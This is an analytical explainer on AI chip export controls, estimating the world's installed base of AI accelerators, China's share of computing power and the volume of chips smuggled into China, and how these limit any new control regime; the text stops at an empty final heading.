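# AI chips already sold or smuggled, and the limit they set on new controls

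## Why chips already sold limit a new control regime

Controls on AI chips are rules about who may buy, hold or use the specialised processors that companies develop and run AI on. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Some researchers want much broader controls, up to a treaty that would cap the size of AI development in every country.

Millions of AI chips would already be in customers' hands when any new control regime began. Nvidia, the American company that sells the most, had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation to customers outside China by October 2025, according to Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) checked those totals against Nvidia's revenue and found slightly more Hoppers and about 15% fewer Blackwells. Smugglers have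 also taken chips into China in breach of US rules. Whoever drafts a new regime must decide what to do about all these chips or accept whatever their holders can do with them.

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Other AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip released in 2022. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design competing chips.

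Training creates a model. The chips pass text or other data through it, measure the error in its output, and adjust its weights (internal numbers, of which a large model has hundreds of billions or more) to make the error slightly smaller. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One copy needs few chips, but a company with millions of users needs many copies.

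A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. An H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so a single one would need about 128 years at top speed to complete that training run. A thousand would need 47 days, or about three months at half speed, the rate the paper assumes in its cost estimates.

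A leading model takes thousands of chips because training it on too few could take a century. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so they have to sit together or have very fast links between them. The biggest models now take tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025). Developers need still more chips for research on new designs, which used most of the computing power of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024.

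Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts express their computing power as a number of H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI trends, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations instead. The choice seldom matters, because a chip can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

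The H100e value of a Blackwell chip depends on whether developers can use its fast 4-bit mode, which Hoppers lack. One Blackwell model, the B300, runs three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8. H100e also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, which makes it better at inference, yet both count as one H100e.

### Rules that attach to chips, and to sales

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build a model. Data and algorithms are hard to regulate because anyone can copy them easily, whereas chips are physical goods. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives the standard case for regulating AI through chips. Advanced training takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Governments can give chips to some actors and keep them from others, and inspectors can count them. Very few companies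 can make them, so a government with influence over those companies can affect almost the whole supply.

A government that controls AI chips through their manufacturers can act most easily at the moment of sale, and most chip rules apply then. An export control requires the seller to get a licence before shipping, but this doesn't affect chips the buyer already has. China's stockpile comes in part from imports before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, as Phillips-Robins points out. US law can also require a licence for resale inside the destination country, but he expects Washington to struggle to stop chips changing hands inside China.

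The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022 and strengthened them on 17 October 2023. BIS said their purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in December it decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies, in some cases on chips already installed abroad.

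Most past chip controls have concerned shipments. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised before November 2026 that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The law firm doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the new approach. Regulators also have little practice with measures that apply retroactively to chips already delivered.

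### The floor

The installed base is all AI chips already made and delivered, whoever holds them. The uncontrolled stock is the part of it that a given regime can neither locate nor compel its holders to declare. The floor is what those holders can do with AI whatever the new rules say. The argument that a floor exists has three premises:

1. Dangerous AI needs AI chips.
2. Chips go on working for years after their sale.
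3. New rules mostly reach new chips.

If all of these hold, a regime that works through chips cannot push capability below what the uncontrolled stock allows.

The arithmetic above and developers' purchases strongly support the need for chips at today's frontier. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, base their draft treaty on that need. They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and keep any collection of more than 16 H100 equivalents inside monitored facilities. They treat smaller collections as tolerable because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years at full speed to reach the prohibited size.

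Algorithmic progress reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given AI capability, so chips already sold can do more each year. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three per year. At that pace, a stock of chips could do in three years what now takes a stock 27 times as large. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind present language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, so the treaty they propose would restrict AI research as well as hardware.

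If the weights of a dangerous model are already circulating, people who hold chips can run it without training their own, so limits on training come too late. Designers of a new control regime can test how much existing chips limit it by working out what the holders of a stock of a given size could train and what they could run.

There is good evidence that chips last for years, but poor evidence on how many. Epoch AI calls the exact lifespan controversial but thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. It is easier to observe how long chips stay useful at the frontier. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that developers had used recent generations to train frontier models for about four years on average. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters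 still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper chips, three years after the H100 appeared. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, and the think tank expects this to shorten how long a chip counts as frontier hardware.

Chips still count toward the floor, though, after they fall behind the frontier. An H100 that no leading laboratory wants any more performs as many operations per second as it did when new, and a buyer with a prohibited project may still want it. The uncontrolled stock shrinks only as chips break down or their holders can no longer power and repair them. Projecting how the stock ages tests this premise. It also helps assess the argument that new chips will soon make the old ones a negligible share of the total. Scher and colleagues reject that argument on the ground that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

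New rules mostly reach new chips, but this is the limit a government can do most to change. It could set up a chip registry that records which chips exist, where they are and who holds them. It could have manufacturers update the firmware, the low-level software stored on a chip or its board. Such an update could perhaps add location verification, a technical check of roughly where a chip is operating. The government could also buy chips back, move them or destroy them. The holder can obstruct each of these measures. An owner can decline to register or sell, and Scher and colleagues observe that an owner can also choose not to install an update. They therefore argue that inspectors must find the chips first, because no current technique lets them verify the use of hardware whose location they don't know.

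Whether the third premise is right to say "mostly" depends on how far registration, updates and purchase can shrink the uncontrolled stock of chips. Two estimates are needed first to size that stock: how many chips exist and who can reach them, and how many of those were smuggled.

Suppose a regime accounts for every chip except 1,000 H100s, all in one building and well connected. Running at half speed, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's threshold for prohibiting training, in about 23 days. They would be one in seven thousand of the Nvidia chips that Huang counted. Even an exceptionally complete registry, covering 99.9% of the installed base, could therefore miss several clusters of this size.

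Chip rules cannot prevent training runs small enough to use only chips outside the regime's control, but those runs also need electricity, data and people who know how to train models. Scher and colleagues put the number of people able to contribute to frontier research at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to watch. A regime that acts on those people may limit some of the runs that chip rules cannot. The uncontrolled chips are also no argument against controls on projects too large to run on them, since a developer who needs 100,000 chips gets little help from 1,000 hidden ones.

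Monitored chips also limit a new control regime, because a government can expel the inspectors. Breakout time is how long a holder of chips would need to build a prohibited system after deciding to do so. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in existence, even monitored ones, may make breakout time too short for others to intervene. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still propose keeping the chips, to preserve the uses of existing AI, so their plan relies on verification and on a political judgement that the states involved will enforce it.

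### The floor depends on the coalition

The coalition is the group of states that take part in a regime and enforce it on their own territory. Which chips count as uncontrolled stock depends on which states are members.

A US export rule could not reach a few thousand Nvidia chips that were imported before October 2023 and are now in a data centre owned by the Chinese state. The United States could refuse to sell more, but it could not send an inspector or require the operator to declare the chips. Under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese officials could order the operator to declare the same chips, and the agreement could entitle American inspectors to see them.

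Export rules do not cover chips installed in the United States. Phillips-Robins put the US advantage over China in installed computing power at more than tenfold in December 2025. Leaving those chips uncontrolled makes sense if the aim is to keep China behind. If the aim is to stop anyone from training a model above a certain size, the rules miss the world's largest stock of chips, which only a domestic law or a treaty would cover.

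Chinese companies rent AI chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress projection that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. A US–China agreement would bind the Chinese customers, but inspectors would need the host state's consent to enter the data centres.

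Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Both figures are rough and concern how far developers trail one another, which is only loosely connected to who owns how many chips. But they suggest that adding China to a halt would gain more time than adding any other single country.

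A regime can ask its members what chips they hold, but members may lie. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so their draft lets each side gather its own intelligence and provides for inspections at short notice. They also expect the two powers to draw in nearly every other state by offering access to AI infrastructure to those that join and sanctioning those that refuse. No government has yet tried this. A state that stayed outside would keep the chips it had already bought, and owners elsewhere who disliked the new rules could try to ship their chips there before the coalition had finished counting.

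## Counting the world's AI chips and who can reach them

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, so researchers estimate the installed base from company accounts. These estimates are fairly good for the total and for the biggest buyers, but poor for the chips that new controls would have most trouble reaching.

### From revenue to a number of chips

The calculation behind the main public sales database appears in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. For Nvidia it has four steps:

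1. Take the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing products, and subtract a few per cent for software and cloud services.
2. Split the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price, which gives a number of chips.
4. Convert the number of chips into H100e.

The number of chips sold can be estimated from revenue, as with the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to sell in China under US rules. From February 2024 to January 2025, H20s brought in about 13% of Nvidia's $102.3 billion in revenue from computing products, or $13.3 billion. At an average price of about $12,200, that is roughly 1.1 million chips. An H20 performs only 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips add up to about 163,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Reuters reported analysts' estimates of about 1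 million H20s for 2024, which is close, though the analysts may well have relied on the same price reports.

Price is the least certain input to the chip count. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips sold outside China earned Nvidia about $126 billion through October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Jensen Huang said 4 million Hoppers brought in $100 billion, which implies $25,000 each, but both of his numbers look rounded. Epoch AI settled on 4.3 million chips.

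Other companies reveal less. Google does not say how many of its TPUs (Tensor Processing Units, the AI chips it designs for itself) it has bought. Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, the firm that turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from the factory, and from a price based on the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies on one disclosure of sales volume and on what it knows of Amazon's large data centres. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates.

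Epoch AI says that for most of its estimates, the top of the 90% confidence range is about twice the bottom. It is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in its Amazon numbers. The errors partly cancel when the estimates are added up, provided they aren't all in the same direction.

### The world total and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's cumulative AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch later estimated that the total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, because chips weaker than the H100, such as Google's older TPUs, roughly offset the faster Blackwells.

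Epoch AI last updated the sales database on 24 November 2026. According to its newest findings, in *AI chips*, the computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

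The world stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were added that year. If 2026 brings 2.5 times as much, the stock will grow by another 33 million, to roughly 53 million. Epoch AI also reports that total computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the same growth in 2026 would give 52 million. Both estimates use the same sales data, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent.

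On this path, the last three months of 2026 alone would add about 11 million H100e, more than half the total a year earlier. A regime that covers only chips sold after it starts would exclude about that much more for each quarter of negotiation.

### Owners, users and locations

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Such companies are called hyperscalers, after the size of their data centres. Google has the most computing power, around 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or a quarter of the world total. Its own TPUs provide almost 4 million of those, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

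A government that wanted to register chips could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power by dealing with five firms, all under US jurisdiction. Apart from the Chinese share, the remainder is about a quarter of the total, or nearly 5 million H100e. It belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI (now part of SpaceX), and many others that Epoch AI does not list separately.

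OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so its counts don't show who trains which models with them. It also defines ownership loosely. Some data centres belong partly to outside investors or to the firm that developed the site, and lenders may hold a claim on the chips as collateral. A rule requiring chips to be declared would have to specify which of these parties must declare them.

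Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. A US law could therefore reach nearly three-quarters of that computing power without any other country's help, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover a little over 80%. Some of the chips may have moved since.

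Many of the chips sit in very large data centres. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. A Google site in Nebraska held the record in August 2024 with about 80,000 H100e, and a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held it in June 2025 with about 300,000. New Carlisle later grew to roughly 700,000 H100e, equal to about 3.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it.

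Large AI data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and building permits. But in early 2026 the ones it had located held only a minority of the world's estimated stock of AI chips. Some of the rest are probably in large sites that Epoch AI had not yet examined, and some are in ordinary commercial data centres that look like any other. The split between the two matters a great deal to inspectors, but sales data don't show it.

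### China's share: 5%, 10% or 14%

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading US hyperscalers, by Epoch AI's count. The count includes Huawei chips and legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips, but not smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to count everything that Chinese developers can use. It reaches 2.8 million H100e, or about 14% of the same world total, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It adds up four classes:

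- chips bought legally from foreign companies, over 460,000 H100e;
- smuggled chips, about 452,000;
- chips designed by Chinese companies, about 904,000;
- chips rented abroad, about 1,026,000.

The two counts agree where they cover the same chips. Just over 5% of 20 million is a little more than 1 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's legal imports and 700,000 H100e of Huawei chips total about 1.16 million. This agreement is weak evidence, since ChinaTalk takes most of those numbers from Epoch AI. The remaining gap of about 1.7 million H100e consists of rented chips (1.03 million), smuggled chips (0.45 million) and the output of smaller Chinese designers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon (0.2 million).

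Legal imports are the best-documented class because the sellers are public companies. China probably bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor to the H100, before the US controls of October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which met the new limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly, and Chinese buyers bought about 120,000 of each in the year before the United States restricted those too. They then bought about 1.5 million of the next chip, the H20, before the United States stopped those sales in April 2025.

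Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the domestic class, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Chinese firms designed the chips in this class, but a foreign company made many of the parts. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in breach of US rules. Huawei had also stockpiled more than a year's worth of fast memory before controls on it took effect. Once the stockpiles run out, Huawei's output will depend on what China can make. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Nvidia's output is growing so fast, however, that 4% of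 it in 2026 could be about as much as Huawei had made in all previous years.

Rented chips are the largest class and have the poorest evidence. ChinaTalk estimated this class with a Monte Carlo simulation. It listed known projects and gave each a range of possible sizes, then drew a random value from every range and added them up, repeating this 200,000 times and taking the middle result as the estimate. The largest single source of uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The model also included a multiplier for undiscovered projects, which is little more than a guess. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

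The distance between China and a rented data centre probably doesn't prevent large training runs, because the chips that have to exchange results quickly are in the same cluster. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for such runs, citing the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. One reader of the article disagreed for the same reason given here, and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. If the reader is right, estimates of what Chinese developers can train should include rented clusters.

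ChinaTalk got its range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million by adding the lower bounds for the four classes and, separately, their upper bounds. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so if their errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is narrower than the one ChinaTalk gives.

Several other estimates support this rough size. A companion article also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies need to train and serve their models. ChinaTalk finds this somewhat reassuring but claims to be right only within an order of magnitude. The 10% that Epoch AI derives from customs records is close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips physically in China, about 1.8 million H100e or 9% of the total. A commenter pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power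 at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025, which equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations.

### Licensed chips and delivered chips

The United States licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. If all were H200s and all arrived, they would roughly triple China's stock of legally imported computing power.

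A licence only permits a sale. The buyer must still place the order, China must let the chips in, and Nvidia or AMD must make them while American customers also want every chip available. In April 2026 Epoch AI described Nvidia as still preparing to export the H200. ChinaTalk left pending orders for the H200 and AMD's MI325X out of its total because nobody had confirmed them. Epoch AI's method automatically leaves out undelivered chips because it starts from revenue, which Nvidia books on delivery. Adding licences to a sales-based count will therefore count some chips twice and include others that may never ship.

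The safest course for anyone designing a control regime is to count licensed chips separately until the seller reports delivery. These chips are easier to trace than most, at least at first, because the licence names the buyer. Later resale inside China could mean that the named buyer no longer has them.

### Classes of chips by reach

The table sorts the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 by who could reach each class. It assumes a coalition that excludes China but includes the United States and the countries where Chinese companies rent chips.

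| Class | Size, million H100e | Range | Who could reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in coalition states that could be declared | about 17 | 15–18 | Coalition governments, through the owners |
| Chips abroad rented to outsiders | 1.0 | 0.6–1.8 | The host state and the cloud company |
| Legal sales to non-members | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 | The Chinese government |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45–0.66 | 0.2–1.6 | The Chinese government, if it looked for them |
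| Chips made by non-members | 0.9, of which Huawei 0.7 | 0.56–1.1 | The Chinese government |
| Consumer graphics cards | No good count; perhaps several million on paper | Unknown | Nobody, in practice |

The first row is Epoch AI's total of 20 million H100e minus the chips in that total that belong in other rows. To avoid counting chips twice, it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips, legal sales to China and Huawei's chips. Smuggled chips are in Epoch AI's total because Nvidia sold them before they were smuggled, and rented chips are in it because they are in coalition data centres. The total does not include chips from the smaller Chinese designers, so their 0.2 million H100e is added to the 20 million.

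The first row is a remainder, so it also includes chips in any other country that stays out and chips whose owners would rather not declare them. The 17 million is therefore the most that declarations could cover. The range allows for errors in the rows below it, but not in the world total.

The rented and smuggled rows don't overlap, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both count chips as smuggled only if someone physically moved them into China. The higher figure for smuggled chips in the table is Epoch AI's median. Rented chips and Chinese purchases could overlap slightly, where a Chinese company owns the chips it runs abroad.

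Unlike the chips in the other Chinese rows, rented chips stay in a country that inspectors may be able to enter, and their operator can cut off a customer within minutes. If the coalition can make cloud companies identify their customers, about 1 million H100e moves from the uncertain part of the table to the controllable part. That leaves about 1.8 million physically in China, or 9% of the world stock.

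If China joined the coalition, its legal imports and domestic chips, together about 1.4 million H100e, would come within reach. The smuggled chips would still be a problem, since their holders have reason to hide them from everyone. The lowest and highest estimates of smuggled chips differ by about 1.4 million H100e, which is 1,400 times the size of the hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s that could break the draft treaty's training limit.

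Gaming graphics cards can also run and train AI models, and Epoch AI notes that some AI practitioners use them, but neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk includes them in its count. Nvidia's accounts allow a crude estimate of how much computing power they add. Its data-centre division brought in $115.3 billion in the year to January 2025, more than 80% of the company's revenue, so everything else it sold came to less than $29 billion. If buyers had spent all of that on gaming cards at the H100's price per operation, they would have acquired about 1.2 million H100e that year. Gaming cards usually cost much less per operation, so several years of sales could add up to several million H100e of theoretical computing power.

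In practice these cards are worth less than that to anyone with a prohibited project. They have little memory, they lack the fast links that a large training run needs, and they are scattered across millions of homes. A determined buyer could still collect a few thousand without attracting as much attention as an order for H100s would.

### Where the count goes wrong

The choice of performance measure can change estimates of China's computing power more than any new discovery about smuggling. H100e leaves out memory, so for inference it undervalues the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory. IFP calculated that the H20 runs inference 20% faster than the H100. By that measure, China's 1.5 million H20s are worth 1.8 million H100s rather than 224,000, and its legal imports total about 2 million rather than under half a million. IFP was arguing for a ban on the H20 at the time, but ChinaTalk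 also calls it arguably the better inference chip.

The figure of 700,000 H100e for Huawei's chips, by contrast, may be too high. On paper a 910C is worth 0.77 of an H100, but IFP cites reports that it reaches about 60% of the H100's performance at inference. Nobody outside China has thoroughly tested large clusters of these chips.

Counting chips by their capacity for inference would also raise the figures for many chips outside China. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic alone. H100e is accurate enough for a regime that limits training, but a regime that limits how many copies of a model someone can run needs a measure like Epoch AI's, which may change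 which holders cause concern.

The count also includes chips that are not running. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The servers then go to the final buyer, who may take weeks or months more to install them. If this takes two months in all, the projection above implies that about 7 or 8 million H100e, about a seventh of the world stock, would be in transit or in storage at the end of 2026. Inspectors who counted only working data centres would miss these chips even if nobody had hidden any. Both counts would leave out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold.

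Epoch AI's count includes chips that have broken down or been scrapped, but this makes little difference to the world total. Based on its growth figures, only about 1.7 million of the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 had been sold before 2024. Even if all of those chips had failed, the total would drop by less than a tenth.

The effect on China's legal imports could be much larger because those chips are older. China bought nearly half of them, about 217,000 of 463,000 H100e, before the October 2023 rules. ChinaTalk does not subtract failed chips either. If the A100s and H800s wear out on schedule, the legally imported stock will shrink by nearly half unless the newly licensed chips replace them.

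## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

There are no sales figures for smuggled chips, so researchers start with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and estimate how many others went unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt, estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would supply more than half of the AI computing power in China.

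Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. One is based on diversion, when chips leave legitimate supply chains on the way to China, and the other on resale by dealers inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

### The known cases

Epoch AI's list of diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 has twelve entries, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them account for almost 90% of the computing power. The larger is the alleged diversion of Nvidia-based servers made by the Californian company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which Epoch AI estimates at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported, or about 111,000 H100e. The remaining ten cases add up to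 about 28,000 H100e, and the smallest involves six A100s.

The total in H100e is much higher than the number of chips because the two big cases include many Blackwells. A B200, the Blackwell model that Chinese buyers most wanted in 2025, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

The true total could be lower than the list suggests, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. But the list omits every scheme that nobody has reported. Epoch AI thinks the omissions matter more and is almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e.

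### How the detection rate drives the total

The detection rate is the share of all diverted computing power that has come to light. Epoch AI's diversion model reduces the known cases to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides by the detection rate. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, but a single calculation with middle values comes close to the same answer:

1. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China. Three-quarters of 141,000 H100e is about 106,000.
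2. It assumes that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Half of 111,000 is about 56,000.
3. Adding 28,000 for the ten smaller cases gives 190,000.
4. Epoch AI takes the reporting to be about 80% accurate, which leaves 152,000.
5. If a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, the total is four times that, or 608,000.

The median of Epoch AI's full diversion model is about 530,000. Changing only the detection rate in the last step gives very different totals:

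| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 |
| 25% | 608,000 |
| 50% | 304,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full model's 90% range is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate could account for nearly all of that spread. Epoch AI's median estimate of that rate is about 25%. Its main text gives a range of 10–80%, but a note gives 10–60%. With a maximum of 60%, the lowest estimate in the table would rise to about 250,000.

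Nobody has measured a detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable for schemes that ran for years and left invoices, but weaker for someone who sold a few dozen chips once.

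The model also uses the same detection rate for schemes of every size. If half of the computing power in large schemes had been discovered, but only a tenth of that in small ones, the two large cases would imply about 258,000 H100e and the ten small ones about 226,000, for a total of 484,000. That total is only a fifth lower, but nearly half of it would come from small schemes, which would be harder for inspectors to trace.

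### Counting dealers inside China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise them, and reporters can find and question the dealers. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and a month later *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips.

Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and end users arrange the rest, so the total rises to about 146,000. The full simulation tends to give higher numbers because a few very large dealers can raise the total far more than small ones can lower it.

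The number of dealers in 2025 is less certain because reporters wrote less about it, so Epoch AI widened the range to 20–200. It also allowed for much bigger dealers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese buyers bought more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in that period, nearly $400 million of them from one dealer.

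The evidence on volume per dealer is weak. The top of the assumed range is almost 60 times the bottom, and much of the evidence is what dealers told reporters about their own business. Dealers also sell to one another, so adding up their sales could count some chips more than once.

The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion model because its evidence includes indictments with specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because averaging favours high values. For example, draws of 200,000 and 2 million average 1.1 million, while their geometric mean is 630,000. The geometric mean of the two models' medians would be about 610,000, a small difference compared with the range.

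Averaging also narrowed the range, which is harder to justify because the two models share some evidence. Combining estimates should reduce the uncertainty if their errors are independent. However, the *Financial Times* found that Supermicro servers were popular on the Chinese market, so some of the chips behind the resale figures may be the same ones in the Supermicro case. The range should probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

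### Earlier and lower estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, cloud companies acting as fronts buy large quantities from server makers and pass some of the chips on.

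CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, and one Chinese start-up founder gave a similar figure for the number in the country. CNAS calls the listings patchy and probably unreliable, but they suggest that the median is the right order of magnitude.

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and counted each chip as one H100e. It then simulated 2025 separately and added 312,000 H100e, for a total of 452,000. Epoch AI's version of the CNAS model, in which about a third of the chips were older A100s, gives 103,000 H100e for 2024. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

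Most of the gap between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates comes from 2025, for which Epoch AI estimates 480,000 H100e. A little over half of that year's difference comes from the number of chips, which Epoch AI puts at 280,000 and ChinaTalk at 216,000. The rest comes from the types of chips assumed. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, citing the Supermicro indictment, the Megaspeed reports and the *Financial Times*. That evidence is fairly good, so Epoch AI's conversion to H100e is probably the better one.

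Each of the three medians lies within the other two estimates' ranges where they cover the same period. This agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would give, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS result and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers and sales volumes from CNAS. New cases also change the estimates a lot. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

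### What the courts have established

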